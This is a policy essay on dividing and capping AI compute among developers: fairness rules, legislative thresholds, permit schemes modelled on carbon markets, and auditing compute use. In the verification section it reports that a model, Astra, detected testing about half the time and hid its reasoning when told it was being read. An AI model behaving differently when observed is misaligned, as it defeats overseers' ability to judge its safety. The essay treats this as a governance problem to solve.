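When network engineers divide capacity among users, they often use a rule that they call "proportional fairness". Despite the name, it is a different idea from Broome's. The engineers' rule, log-proportional fairness, is the feasible allocation that maximises

log x_1 + log x_2 + … + log x_n,

where x_i is the share of developer i. The formula contains no claims. "Proportional" refers to percentage gains and losses.

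There is a simple test for whether an allocation x is log-proportionally fair. Take any other feasible allocation y, work out each developer's gain or loss as a fraction of its share under x, and add up the results. Allocation x passes if the total is never positive:

(y_1 − x_1)/x_1 + (y_2 − x_2)/x_2 + … + (y_n − x_n)/x_n ≤ 0.

The test works because a small increase in x_i raises log x_i by roughly that increase divided by x_i. If switching to y had a positive total, moving a small part of the way towards y would raise the sum of the logarithms, so x could not have been the maximum. (This assumes that any mixture of two feasible allocations is also feasible.)

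Suppose A and B share 40 units, and each could use all of them. Giving A 30 and B 10 fails the test, because if they moved to 20 each, A would lose 33% and B would gain 100%, which sum to +67%. Giving them 20 each passes, because if they moved to 30 and 10, A would gain 50% and B would lose 50%, which sum to zero. The answer would still be 20 each if A's claim were three times as strong as B's, whereas Broome's theory would give A 30 units.

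Log-proportional fairness doesn't always lead to equal shares. Suppose developers A, B and C share two data centres with 30 units of capacity each. B uses only the first and C uses only the second, but every unit of A's work takes up a unit of capacity in both. Equal shares would be 15 each. Under the log-proportional rule, A gets 10 and the others get 20 each, because A's work uses twice as much capacity. Moving from equal shares to this allocation reduces A's share by 33% and increases B's and C's by 33% each. The percentage gains add up to more than the loss, so equal shares fail the test. Total work also rises from 45 units to 50.

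A regulator can make the rule account for claims by giving each developer a weight w_i and maximising the sum of w_i × log x_i. If all the developers draw on one pool and none reaches its maximum, their shares are proportional to the weights. Weighting each developer by the strength of its claim gives the same answer as Sharadin's formula, but only because the regulator has added Broome's idea to a rule that did not contain it.

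### Dividing 40 units among three developers

Economists use the term "claims problem", or "bankruptcy problem", for cases where people claim more in total than there is to divide. Barry O'Neill studied the problem in 1982 using cases from the Talmud, the ancient collection of Jewish law, and Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler published *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud* in 1985. In this literature, a "claim" may be just a demand that no one has a duty to meet.

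Suppose A wants 60 units of compute, B wants 30 and C wants 10, but their combined limit is 40. These requests match the yearly use assumed earlier for the three developers, if one unit is 10 million chip-hours. Together they want 100 units, so they have to give up 60.

**The proportional rule** gives everyone the same percentage of what they want. With 40 units available and 100 wanted, that is 40%, so A gets 24 units, B gets 12 and C gets 4.

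**Constrained equal awards** gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they want. An equal division would be 13.3 units each, but C wants only 10, so C gets 10 and A and B get 15 each.

**Constrained equal losses** instead takes the same amount from everyone, except that nobody can lose more than they asked for. An equal loss would be 20 units each, but C asked for only 10. A and B therefore split the remaining loss of 50, at 25 each, which leaves A with 35, B with 5 and C with nothing.

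**The Talmud rule** applies constrained equal awards to half of each request if the limit is less than half the total requested. If the limit is higher, everyone gets half their request, and the regulator divides the rest so that losses are as equal as possible without anyone losing more than half. Here the limit is 40 and half the total is 50, so the regulator works from the halved requests of 30, 15 and 5. C gets 5, B gets 15 and A gets the remaining 20.

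| Rule | A gets (cut) | B gets (cut) | C gets (cut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 24 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 4 (60%) |
| Constrained equal awards | 15 (75%) | 15 (50%) | 10 (0%) |
| Constrained equal losses | 35 (42%) | 5 (83%) | 0 (100%) |
| Talmud | 20 (67%) | 15 (50%) | 5 (50%) |
| Log-proportional, unweighted | 15 (75%) | 15 (50%) | 10 (0%) |
| Log-proportional, weighted by request | 24 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 4 (60%) |

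Unweighted log-proportional fairness gives the same result as constrained equal awards because the developers share one pool and none may get more than it wants. The test confirms this, since moving from 15, 15 and 10 to the proportional shares would raise A's share by 60% but lower B's by 20% and C's by 60%, a total of −20%. Weights of 60, 30 and 10 give the proportional shares instead.

The Talmud rule comes from a puzzle about a man who dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to three creditors. If he leaves 100, the Talmud awards each creditor a third of it. If he leaves 200, they get 50, 75 and 75. If he leaves 300, they get 50, 100 and 150. The first division is equal and the last is proportional. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* describes a literature spanning 1,500 years on how to reconcile the three divisions. Aumann and Maschler showed that all three follow from the principle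 of dividing the contested amount equally.

That principle originally settled a dispute between two people over a garment. The encyclopedia article *Contested garment rule* explains that a person who claims only part of the total concedes the rest to the other person, and the two split equally whatever they both claim. The Talmud rule is the only one that divides every pair's combined share this way. In the table, A and B have 35 units between them. B claims only 30, so it concedes 5 to A. They split the other 30 equally, which gives A 20 and B 15. The same calculation gives C 5 units, half of the 10 it disputes with either A or B.

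### What each rule favours

Constrained equal awards favours small developers. It suits a regulator who thinks every developer has an equal claim to the common pool, up to what it can use, and it would let C carry on as if there were no cap. But a developer with millions of users might object to getting no more than a developer with half its demand.

Constrained equal losses favours the largest developer. It puts C out of business, although its principle that everyone should sacrifice the same amount sounds reasonable. It also conflicts with Broome's requirement that weaker claims get some satisfaction. Neither version of log-proportional fairness could leave C with nothing, because the logarithm of a share falls without limit as the share approaches zero.

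The proportional rule cuts large and small developers by the same percentage, though a 60% cut may be fatal for a company that needs a minimum amount of compute to train anything. The Talmud rule helps small developers when compute is very scarce and large ones when the shortage is mild. Oddly, if the limit in this example rose from 40 units to 60, A would get all 20 extra units, and B and C would still have 15 and 5.

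All four of the economists' rules give equal shares to developers with equal requests, so equal treatment alone cannot settle which rule is fairest. Heilmann and Wintein (2015) argue in *How to be fairer* that a general principle of fairness does not imply the proportional rule. Broome's theory supports shares of 24, 12 and 4 only if the developers have equally strong claims to everything they ask for, and wanting 60 units does not by itself give A a claim to them.

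When some claims are stronger than others, the absolute priority rule proposed by Wintein and Heilmann considers both the strength and the amount of each claim. Suppose C's claim is four times as strong as the others because it does medical research. The regulator multiplies each request by its strength to get 60, 30 and 40, and divides the 40 units in that ratio. C's share would be 12.3 units, but it requested only 10, so it gets 10. A and B divide the remaining 30 in the ratio 2:1, so A gets 20 and B gets 10. Comparative fairness alone would require C's claim to be four times as satisfied as A's or B's. Since C cannot be more than 100% satisfied, A and B could be at most 25% satisfied. They would get 15 and 7.5 units, leaving 7.5 unused.

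### Exaggerated requests and split companies

Developers would have an incentive to manipulate any of these rules. The most obvious way is to ask for more compute than they want, and another is to split into two companies that file separate requests. The following table shows what A would get in total if it asked for 70 units instead of 60, or split into two companies that asked for 30 each, while B and C remained honest.

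| Rule | Honest request | A asks for 70 | A splits in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 24 | 25.5 | 24 |
| Constrained equal awards | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Constrained equal losses | 35 | 40 | 26.7 |
| Talmud | 20 | 20 | 23.3 |

Exaggeration works best under constrained equal losses, where adding 10 units to its request would give A all the compute. Under the proportional rule, each exaggeration gains a developer a little compute and leaves less for the others. If all three developers doubled their requests, their shares would not change, but if A and B doubled theirs and C did not, C's share would fall from 4 units to about 2.1. If a regulator used the proportional rule without checking requests, developers would soon inflate them far beyond what they need.

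Under constrained equal awards, a developer gains nothing useful by exaggerating how much it wants, unless it can sell the surplus. Developers that get less than they want all receive the same share, and asking for more doesn't change that. C could get 13.3 units by pretending to want 30, but it can use only 10. Under the Talmud rule, A gains nothing by exaggerating in this example, but C could double its share from 5 units to 10 by asking for 20.

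Splitting has almost the opposite pattern. It makes no difference under the proportional rule, because two requests for 30 units receive the same total as one for 60. It helps a company under constrained equal awards, because each new company counts as another claimant. If A split into six companies that each requested 10 units, they would get 30 in total, twice A's original share. Under constrained equal losses, A would be worse off if it split, but B and C would gain by merging, because their combined request of 40 would get 10 units instead of the total of 5 they get separately.

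The log-proportional rule shares the weaknesses of whichever rule it matches. If the rule has no weights, a developer can gain by splitting, and if the weights come from the developers' own requests, a developer can gain by exaggerating its request.

A regulator could stop most splitting by treating companies under common ownership as one claimant. Exaggeration is harder to prevent, because requests depend on future plans that only the developer knows. The regulator could base allocations on something observable, such as past use, but developers would then have a reason to use more compute before the cap took effect. It could also charge developers for every unit they request, including those they don't receive. At $1 million a unit, A would pay $10 million to request another 10 units and, under the proportional rule, receive only 1.5 more.

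## Should burdens follow compute, revenue, risk or past use?

A developer can easily inflate a request for compute, but it has less control over records of what it has used, earned or spent. A regulator could therefore base burdens on current compute, revenue, past use or the danger of a developer's models. Current laws mostly use compute and money to decide which developers have duties at all. A cap on compute would also need a rule for setting each developer's allowance, and governments have used such rules in climate policy for decades.

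### Which developers the laws cover

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (quoted in O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*). A developer can try to rebut the presumption, but the compute test does not depend on the developer's revenue.

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's amended RAISE Act combines the same two tests. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act has a clause meant to override parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

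The FRONTIER Act also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, and it counts any later fine-tuning towards the total. It then sorts developers into tiers by revenue and by spending on AI development. Anthropic's draft federal bill grew out of its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which combines the EU's lower compute threshold with a test of company size.

| Rule | Training compute | Money |
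|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | No test |
| California's SB 53, heaviest duties | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
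| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | In a year, AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion |

Whether the last column says "and" or "or" can determine which duties a developer has. Suppose a developer D sells nothing, spends $1.5 billion of its investors' money on AI research every year and has trained a model with 10^27 operations. California's heaviest duties don't apply to D, because it has no revenue. For the same reason, D stays in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act. It would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on any model it deployed, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit. Anthropic's framework covers D, because high spending is enough on its own.

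Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), want frontier rules to depend on the company rather than the model. One trigger they suggest is a company's total yearly spending on AI research or compute, which would catch D. Reasoning models strengthen their case because they use extra compute while working on a question, which has loosened the link between training compute and ability. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in startups with limited resources, prefers revenue thresholds because they spare such companies. A revenue test would also spare D, even though D has ample resources.

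*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, with a developer covered if it passes either one. Developers can partly substitute one for the other. For example, human-written data costs a lot but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot of compute. If a law covered only developers that passed both thresholds, a developer could avoid it by staying under either one. Covering those that pass either threshold makes the law harder to avoid, but it also brings in more small companies.

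The same paper discusses what to count. A developer can train a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive "teacher" model, a technique called distillation, and report only the cheap model's cost. Casper and colleagues say that the widely quoted $6 million budget of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of a stronger model that helped to train it. They would count the teacher model but exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, because otherwise a developer just under a threshold could avoid regulation by skipping safety work.

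### Fixed costs and who can afford them

A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. California's revenue test therefore keeps that cost to about 1% of revenue or less for any covered company, at least in the year after the company qualifies.

The FRONTIER Act's large tier offers no such guarantee. A developer could enter it with revenue of just over $50 million in three years, or about $17 million a year, and $5 million is 30% of that annual figure. But it would also have to spend at least $333 million a year on AI, and $5 million is only 1.5% of that. Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a company funded by investment can afford. ArcaMax described a bill for a national AI standard that instead counts frontier developers as large if they had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous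 calendar year.

Five million dollars is an invented figure, and good estimates of the real cost of AI laws are hard to find. The examples that O'Keefe and Frazier collect all come from other fields:

- an impact assessment for the state of California in 2019 forecast initial costs of about $55 billion for businesses complying with its consumer privacy law;
- a 2022 working paper by Francesco Trebbi and colleagues estimated that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation;
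- LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, put the annual cost of complying with financial crime rules in the United States and Canada at $61 billion in 2024;
- a 2017 review of nuclear plants attributed 23% of the cost of their concrete and 41% of the cost of their steel to the premium for nuclear-grade quality.

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. For a developer with a wage bill of $400 million, 1.34% would be about $5.4 million a year, but that covers every kind of regulation. The nuclear figures are much higher because nuclear rules change how companies make the product. An AI law that requires reports would probably create costs like those behind the 1.34% figure, while one that requires developers to secure or redesign their models could create costs more like the nuclear ones.

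O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to make compliance cheaper. AI systems could run safety tests, draft reports and track changes in the law, though they could not guard a data centre. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI tools can do most of the compliance work at a low enough cost. If automation cut the cost of the $5 million duty to $500,000, the smaller company would pay 0.1% of its revenue. This approach is attractive for paperwork but a poor way to time a precaution against a serious danger, because people would go unprotected until the precaution became cheap.

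A regulator can also keep each developer's duties the same but share the cost differently. Suppose developers A, B and C each need a $5 million audit, which would take 5% of C's yearly revenue. If they instead split the $15 million total in proportion to revenue, each pays 0.21% of its revenue, which is $12.7 million for A, $2.1 million for B and $0.2 million for C. Anthropic's framework suggests a common industry fund for evaluators, though the fund's purpose is to keep them independent of the companies they evaluate.

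A could object that it would be paying to make a competitor's dangerous product safe, and that C should bear the cost of controlling a risk C creates. The objection is stronger the larger A's share of the cost and the more directly C competes with it. It is weaker against a fund for things that everyone needs, such as research on testing methods, and revenue is a reasonable basis for sharing those costs. The company that profits from a particular model should normally pay for the model's audit, with public help if the cost would keep out a small developer whose product is worth having.

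### Cliffs and drifting thresholds

A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^26, but only the first makes its developer subject to the FRONTIER Act. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* accepts that most characteristics change gradually, with no "talismanic number" at which they become different in kind. But it argues that governments use thresholds in every other field and manage well enough.

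A cliff changes what developers do just below it. If crossing a line costs $5 million a year, a developer will drop a new project worth $3 million a year that would take it over the line, whether or not the project is dangerous. Where the burden is a payment, a regulator can remove the cliff by charging only for the excess. At 1% of AI revenue above $500 million, a company earning $501 million would pay $10,000 and a company earning $1 billion would pay $5 million. Duties such as audits can't be divided that finely, so the best available solution for them is several smaller cliffs, such as the FRONTIER Act's tiers. The bill also counts money over three years and includes affiliated companies, so a developer cannot easily escape a tier by having one lean year or splitting in two.

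Even a well-chosen compute threshold becomes outdated as technology changes. When researchers proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, a training run of that size cost roughly $100 million, according to O'Keefe and Frazier. If the price of compute halved every two years (an invented rate), the same run would cost $25 million in 2027 and $12.5 million in 2029. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about a tenth as much, or $1.25 million by 2029. Many more companies could then afford a run of either size. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would therefore have covered a new model only if its training also cost more than $100 million.

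Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because equally capable models can then be trained with too little compute to reach the threshold. A legislator who wants to regulate only the leading companies should therefore raise the threshold over time, while one who wants to regulate every model above a given level of danger may have to lower it. The first standard is relative, since a developer's duties depend on how far others have advanced, and the second is absolute.

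The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, tells the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to aim for thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, which is an absolute standard. But it allows the Under Secretary only to raise the thresholds. If a new technique made models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to bring them under the Act. The Act also requires reviews only every two years, whereas Casper and colleagues suggest quarterly or half-yearly updates. Anthropic's framework recommends a yearly review and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense if the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

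### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

The choice of threshold became a public dispute in October 2026, after the press reported that Anthropic was showing its draft bill to members of Congress. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, asked in a post whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), an approving account in a conservative outlet, quotes a related complaint he made in September, that Anthropic and OpenAI have a "duopoly" at the frontier and don't need evaluators to police competitors who have not reached it.

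Anthropic's framework addresses the October objection. A startup that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP would still have no duties until it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and very few startups do either. Amodei made a similar defense in August, before the draft became public. He told critics that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers while helping smaller ones, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue and training costs, Fortune (2026) reported.

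This answer works only if the bill keeps the framework's money test. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, but Baker Botts attributes the money test to the framework rather than to the bill. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply to critics published by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. The reply covers state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic and the lessons of the summer's incidents, but it does not defend the compute line.

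The best part of Sacks's objection is the word "eventually". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, described rulemaking in the draft as "almost nonexistent". If no official could move the 10^25 threshold, cheaper compute would gradually make it irrelevant, and only the money test would exclude small companies.

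Sacks's question about the frontier still seems to be the wrong one, because the case for oversight depends on how dangerous the models are. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could help an amateur make a biological weapon, there would be more reason for oversight if hundreds of companies could train one. If it could do nothing of the kind, the duties would be wasteful even if only two companies had to perform them. Neither Sacks's post nor Anthropic's framework gives much evidence about how dangerous such models are.

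### A cap on capabilities research

Thresholds determine which developers have duties, while a cap limits what all covered developers may do. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) made a detailed proposal for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would publish how they divide their compute among uses, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the companies would then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable.

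Larsen and Dean "roughly estimate" that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, by one year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a stronger regime. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

The cap would cover running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and using AI within the company for any of these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count towards it. Serving customers would not, unless the company trained on the results. In an illustration with a slightly looser limit, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company can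 keep its chips running and earn money from most of them. The website where Dean and Larsen first published the plan has an appendix on how to restrict it to frontier companies.

The same percentage for everyone sounds fair, and it has a definite advantage among competitors. Suppose developers A, B and C, with 600 million, 300 million and 100 million chip-hours a year, each now spend 64% on capabilities research.

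| Developer | Capabilities research now | With a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 384 million chip-hours | 90 million |
| B | 192 million | 45 million |
| C | 64 million | 15 million |

Multiplying every developer's compute total by the same fraction preserves their order and the ratios between them, so A still has twice as much as B and six times as much as C. If a model's performance rises with the logarithm of compute, as k × log x, the performance gap between A and B is k × log(x_A/x_B), which also stays the same. Each developer slows down without falling further behind, so none has much reason to complain of losing ground to the others.

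C may disagree, because a rule that preserves the ranking also keeps C in last place. The cap stops C from trying to catch up by spending nearly all its compute on research while A serves customers. C might also need a minimum amount of compute to train anything useful. At the rate used earlier, 10^15 operations per second for each chip, its yearly allowance of 15 million chip-hours comes to 5.4 × 10^25 operations. Even if C spent all of that on one run, it could no longer train a model above California's line, while A could still train three.

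The ranking can even change when developers start with different shares. If A spends only 20% of its compute on capabilities research (120 million chip-hours) and B spends 60% (180 million), B does more research. A 15% cap leaves A with 90 million and B with 45 million, so A loses a quarter of its research, B loses three-quarters, and A overtakes B. A pure research laboratory like D would lose most, since it has no customers to serve with the other 85% of its chips. A company with a large cloud or chatbot business would lose least. It could also raise its research allowance by buying more chips for customers, because the allowance grows with its total compute. Larsen and Dean's cap therefore limits the share of compute spent on research rather than the amount, and it favours developers that already have a big market.

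### Past use, equal shares, auctions and benchmarks

A regulator could instead fix the total amount of capabilities compute and divide it into permits. It could give the permits away in proportion to past use, which economists call grandfathering. If the total were 150 million chip-hours, A, B and C would get 90 million, 45 million and 15 million. The regulator could also give them 50 million each, or auction all the permits.

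If developers can trade permits, how the permits are first allocated may have little effect on who ends up using them. Suppose permits sell for $2 per chip-hour and, under all three allocation methods, A ends up using 90 million chip-hours, B 45 million and C 15 million. The methods then differ only in who pays.

| Method | A | B | C | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, by past use | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Receives nothing |
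| Free, in equal shares | Pays $80 million | Receives $10 million | Receives $70 million | Receives nothing |
| Auction | Pays $180 million | Pays $90 million | Pays $30 million | Receives $300 million |

Grandfathering gives A permits worth $180 million and C permits worth only $30 million, even though it seems to change nothing. A receives the most simply because it used the most compute.

The EU's carbon market shows how much free allowances can benefit the companies that receive them. When it opened in 2005, power companies received most of their allowances free. A company that burned coal used up allowances it could have sold, so it treated their market price as a cost and raised the price of electricity accordingly. Customers paid for the free allowances through higher bills, and the companies made windfall profits. From 2013, the EU made most power generators buy their allowances at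 auction.

Too many permits can also make a scheme useless. The EU issued more carbon permits than companies needed in its scheme's early years, and the price collapsed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have now fallen by about 47%, according to Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A compute regulator that relied on developers' forecasts could easily repeat the mistake. For example, a cap of 700 million chip-hours would not slow down developers that wanted only 640 million.

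Performance benchmarks are a compromise between free permits and auctions. The EU still gives many factories free allowances, but bases the number on the emissions of the most efficient plants making the same product, so a dirtier factory has to buy the rest. A benchmark for AI compute would have to measure safety rather than efficiency, because rewarding developers that get the most capability out of each chip-hour would encourage the progress that the cap is supposed to slow.

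Christoph proposes something close to this. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, and the developer would need permits for its compute times the multiplier. A run of 100 million chip-hours would need 80 million permits with a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 million with a multiplier of 1.5. If permits were $2 each, a developer whose better safeguards lowered its multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8 would save $140 million, so it would have a strong reason to invest in them. This is the most direct way to make burdens follow risk, provided that the evaluators can measure risk well enough to defend the multiplier against a company with $140 million at stake. Minimum safety standards would still be necessary, because a developer with enough money could otherwise buy the extra permits and go on endangering people.

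### Where the carbon analogy fails

Christoph himself warns against pushing the comparison with carbon emissions too far, because "compute is not harm". A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, so a climate regulator need not consider which factory uses an allowance. But a million chip-hours may produce a harmless model at one company and a dangerous one at another. Risk multipliers adjust for part of this difference.

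Trading creates another difficulty when the cap is meant to slow the most advanced developer. If A buys every permit from B and C, total compute stays at 150 million chip-hours, but the compute A uses for research grows from 90 million to 150 million. The frontier could then advance faster than it would without trade. A regulator could prevent this by limiting how many permits any single developer may hold, but this would lose some of the efficiency that trading is supposed to bring.

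The carbon market covers thousands of power stations and factories, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. One of these companies could buy permits it does not need just to keep them from a rival, which no steelmaker could realistically do with carbon allowances. Rules that make permits expire quickly, or that take back unused ones, would help prevent this.

Windfall profits might also take a different form. A power station needs more allowances for every extra unit of electricity, so power companies passed the price of allowances on to customers. A developer would need permits to train a model but not to answer each user question, so it might not be able to raise its prices in the same way. However, a cap could make developers richer by easing competition. If nobody can spend heavily on the next model, everyone can keep selling the current one for longer. Sacks suspected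 a motive of this kind when he accused the two leading companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law and "form a cartel". The possibility of such gains is a good argument for auctions, which would return some of the money to the public.

### What latecomers can object to

A new developer, E, has no past use, so grandfathering would give it no permits. It would have to buy them from companies that have a strong incentive to keep it out of the market. E can fairly argue that its safety record and plans are as good as theirs, and that the only difference is when it started.

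Established developers can reply that they invested in chips, staff and data centres when the law allowed it, and that a sudden loss would be unfair because they planned in good faith. This is a reason to phase in a new system over a few years, but it hardly justifies a permanent advantage, especially since companies have known for some time that regulation might come. A regulator could start with free permits based on past use and replace, say, a fifth of them with auctioned permits each year. It could also reserve some permits for newcomers. If it reserved 10% of the 150 million chip-hours, E could draw on 15 million, as much as C receives under the grandfathered split.

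Grandfathering can also penalize developers for restraint. A developer that stops using compute for capabilities research for six weeks out of 52 lowers its use for the year by about 11.5%. If the regulator chose 2026 as the base year, developers that paused that autumn could receive smaller allowances than if they had continued. A and B would learn that caution can reduce their allowances. The regulator could avoid this by choosing an earlier base year or by crediting developers for verified pauses. An earlier year would also stop developers from increasing their use to qualify for larger allowances.

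Countries with few chips have a complaint similar to E's. Christoph points out that much of the world depends on a few jurisdictions for chips and cloud services. Developers in countries that depend on them would receive small allowances under any rule based on past use. In some cases, past use is low because another government refused to sell them chips, and it would be strange to restrict developers further because an earlier restriction had limited their use.

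Climate negotiators have argued over similar complaints since at least 1992, when the United Nations climate convention adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Under this principle, all countries have a duty to protect the climate, but richer ones should take the lead. One argument for it is that industrial countries caused most of the problem, and another is that they can better afford to solve it. Many poorer countries add that their people need energy to escape poverty.

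The argument from past responsibility is weaker for compute than for carbon emissions. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so early emitters left less of a limited budget for everyone else. A training run in 2024 does not reduce how much compute can be used safely in 2027. Early developers may still owe something for starting a dangerous race, but their responsibility is harder to measure than tonnes of carbon, and they might answer that others would have started it without them.

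The argument from ability to pay applies much better. Past training has given the leading developers customers, revenue and expertise, which make it easier for them to pay for audits and safety research. Latecomers also benefit from some of the leaders' earlier work, because published research and open models reduce their costs.

Some people in the climate debate think that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere, and that countries should receive emission rights in proportion to their population. Equal claims to compute are harder to defend, because companies design, build and buy chips, whereas nobody made the atmosphere. But people everywhere would bear the risk of a catastrophe, even in countries that train no models, so they have a good claim to a share of what developers pay for permission to create that risk. Christoph would use auction revenue to pay for evaluation and audit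 capacity in countries that lack it. A third of the $300 million in the example would provide $100 million a year for this.

Differentiating between countries makes sense for allowances and payments, but much less for safety tests. A model that helps terrorists make a pathogen is equally dangerous wherever its developer is based, and the people it endangers may live in the same poor country that asked for an exemption. A fund could pay for the developer's tests, but the developer should still have to carry them out.

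Exemptions for poorer countries also need a way to end. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for a fixed list of industrial countries. China was not on the list, and within about a decade it had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter. The United States never ratified the protocol, partly because it set no targets for large developing countries. A compute agreement could instead reduce a country's extra allowance automatically as its developers grew. It should base obligations on the compute developers use rather than where they are registered, since otherwise A could escape them by opening a subsidiary in an exempt country and renting a data centre there.

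## How far can a developer's compliance be checked?

The fairness of a cap on research compute, a permit scheme or a fee based on compute depends on how accurate the figures behind it are. A regulator can count a developer's chips fairly well and, with the developer's records, estimate how much they were used. Finding out what they were used for is much harder, and testers sometimes cannot tell whether a model's safeguards work at all. Outsiders can also see far more of some developers than of others, so the same rule may constrain the more visible developers more.

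### Chips, hours, purposes and safeguards

Suppose developer A reports that it had 600 million chip-hours available last year, used 550 million of them, and devoted 80 million of them to research that makes AI more capable. It also reports that its newest model has safeguards against helping anyone make biological weapons. Each of these claims takes more access to check than the one before.

Checking how much compute a developer uses is mostly counting. Using 600 million chip-hours in a year takes about 68,500 chips running constantly, and the companies that sold the chips have records of the sales. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people can verify now or in the near future.

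An inspector can't tell how long a developer's chips ran by counting them, because some are spares, some are broken and some have just arrived. The inspector can compare the developer's reported usage with its electricity bills, but a precise figure has to come from the developer's own records.

The purpose of the work is even harder to check, because the same chips can serve customers, train a new model or test an old one. An inspector has to look at the code and data, which are trade secrets, and make a judgement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that regulators will find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research. Most research probably mixes the two, and the companies know more about the work than regulators do.

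Safeguards are the hardest to check, because checking them means predicting how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* describes this problem with OpenAI's Astra model. Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Even a complete record of the chip-hours used would not have shown whether Astra was safe.

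Records of compute still matter for checking safeguards. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor who confirms that a safeguard is running must also know that no other computers are running without it. Similarly, to confirm that Anthropic is keeping its promise not to use a new model in research for 14 days, an auditor would need to account for all the compute Anthropic uses.

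### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Lifland wants companies to issue what he calls verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular, audited reports of how they use their compute. The auditor has to establish that the compute it can see was used as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. Larsen and Dean, whose 15% cap on capabilities research depends on such reports, have worked out the procedure in more detail.

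The company starts by logging every job its chips run. For a research job, the log records who owns it, the type of chip, the time, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For customer use, it records the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of it goes into training. It also includes a transcript, unless the company has agreed to protect the customer's privacy by not keeping their data, in which case an auditor has no transcript to read.

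The company then converts different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. The conversion rate can greatly change the result. Suppose a company uses 10 million hours on H100s to serve customers and 4 million hours on a newer chip for research. Research takes 29% of the raw hours, but 50% of the converted hours if one newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, and 55% if it counts as three. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their conversion rates.

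Next, AI systems and staff sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle. Larsen and Dean accept that they can't define capabilities work precisely and that many cases will be borderline. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as the jobs classified as other work can't advance capabilities much.

Under the plan, the company would next publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would then verify them. But some of the auditing would have to happen before publication, because each disclosure would include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities work, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute.

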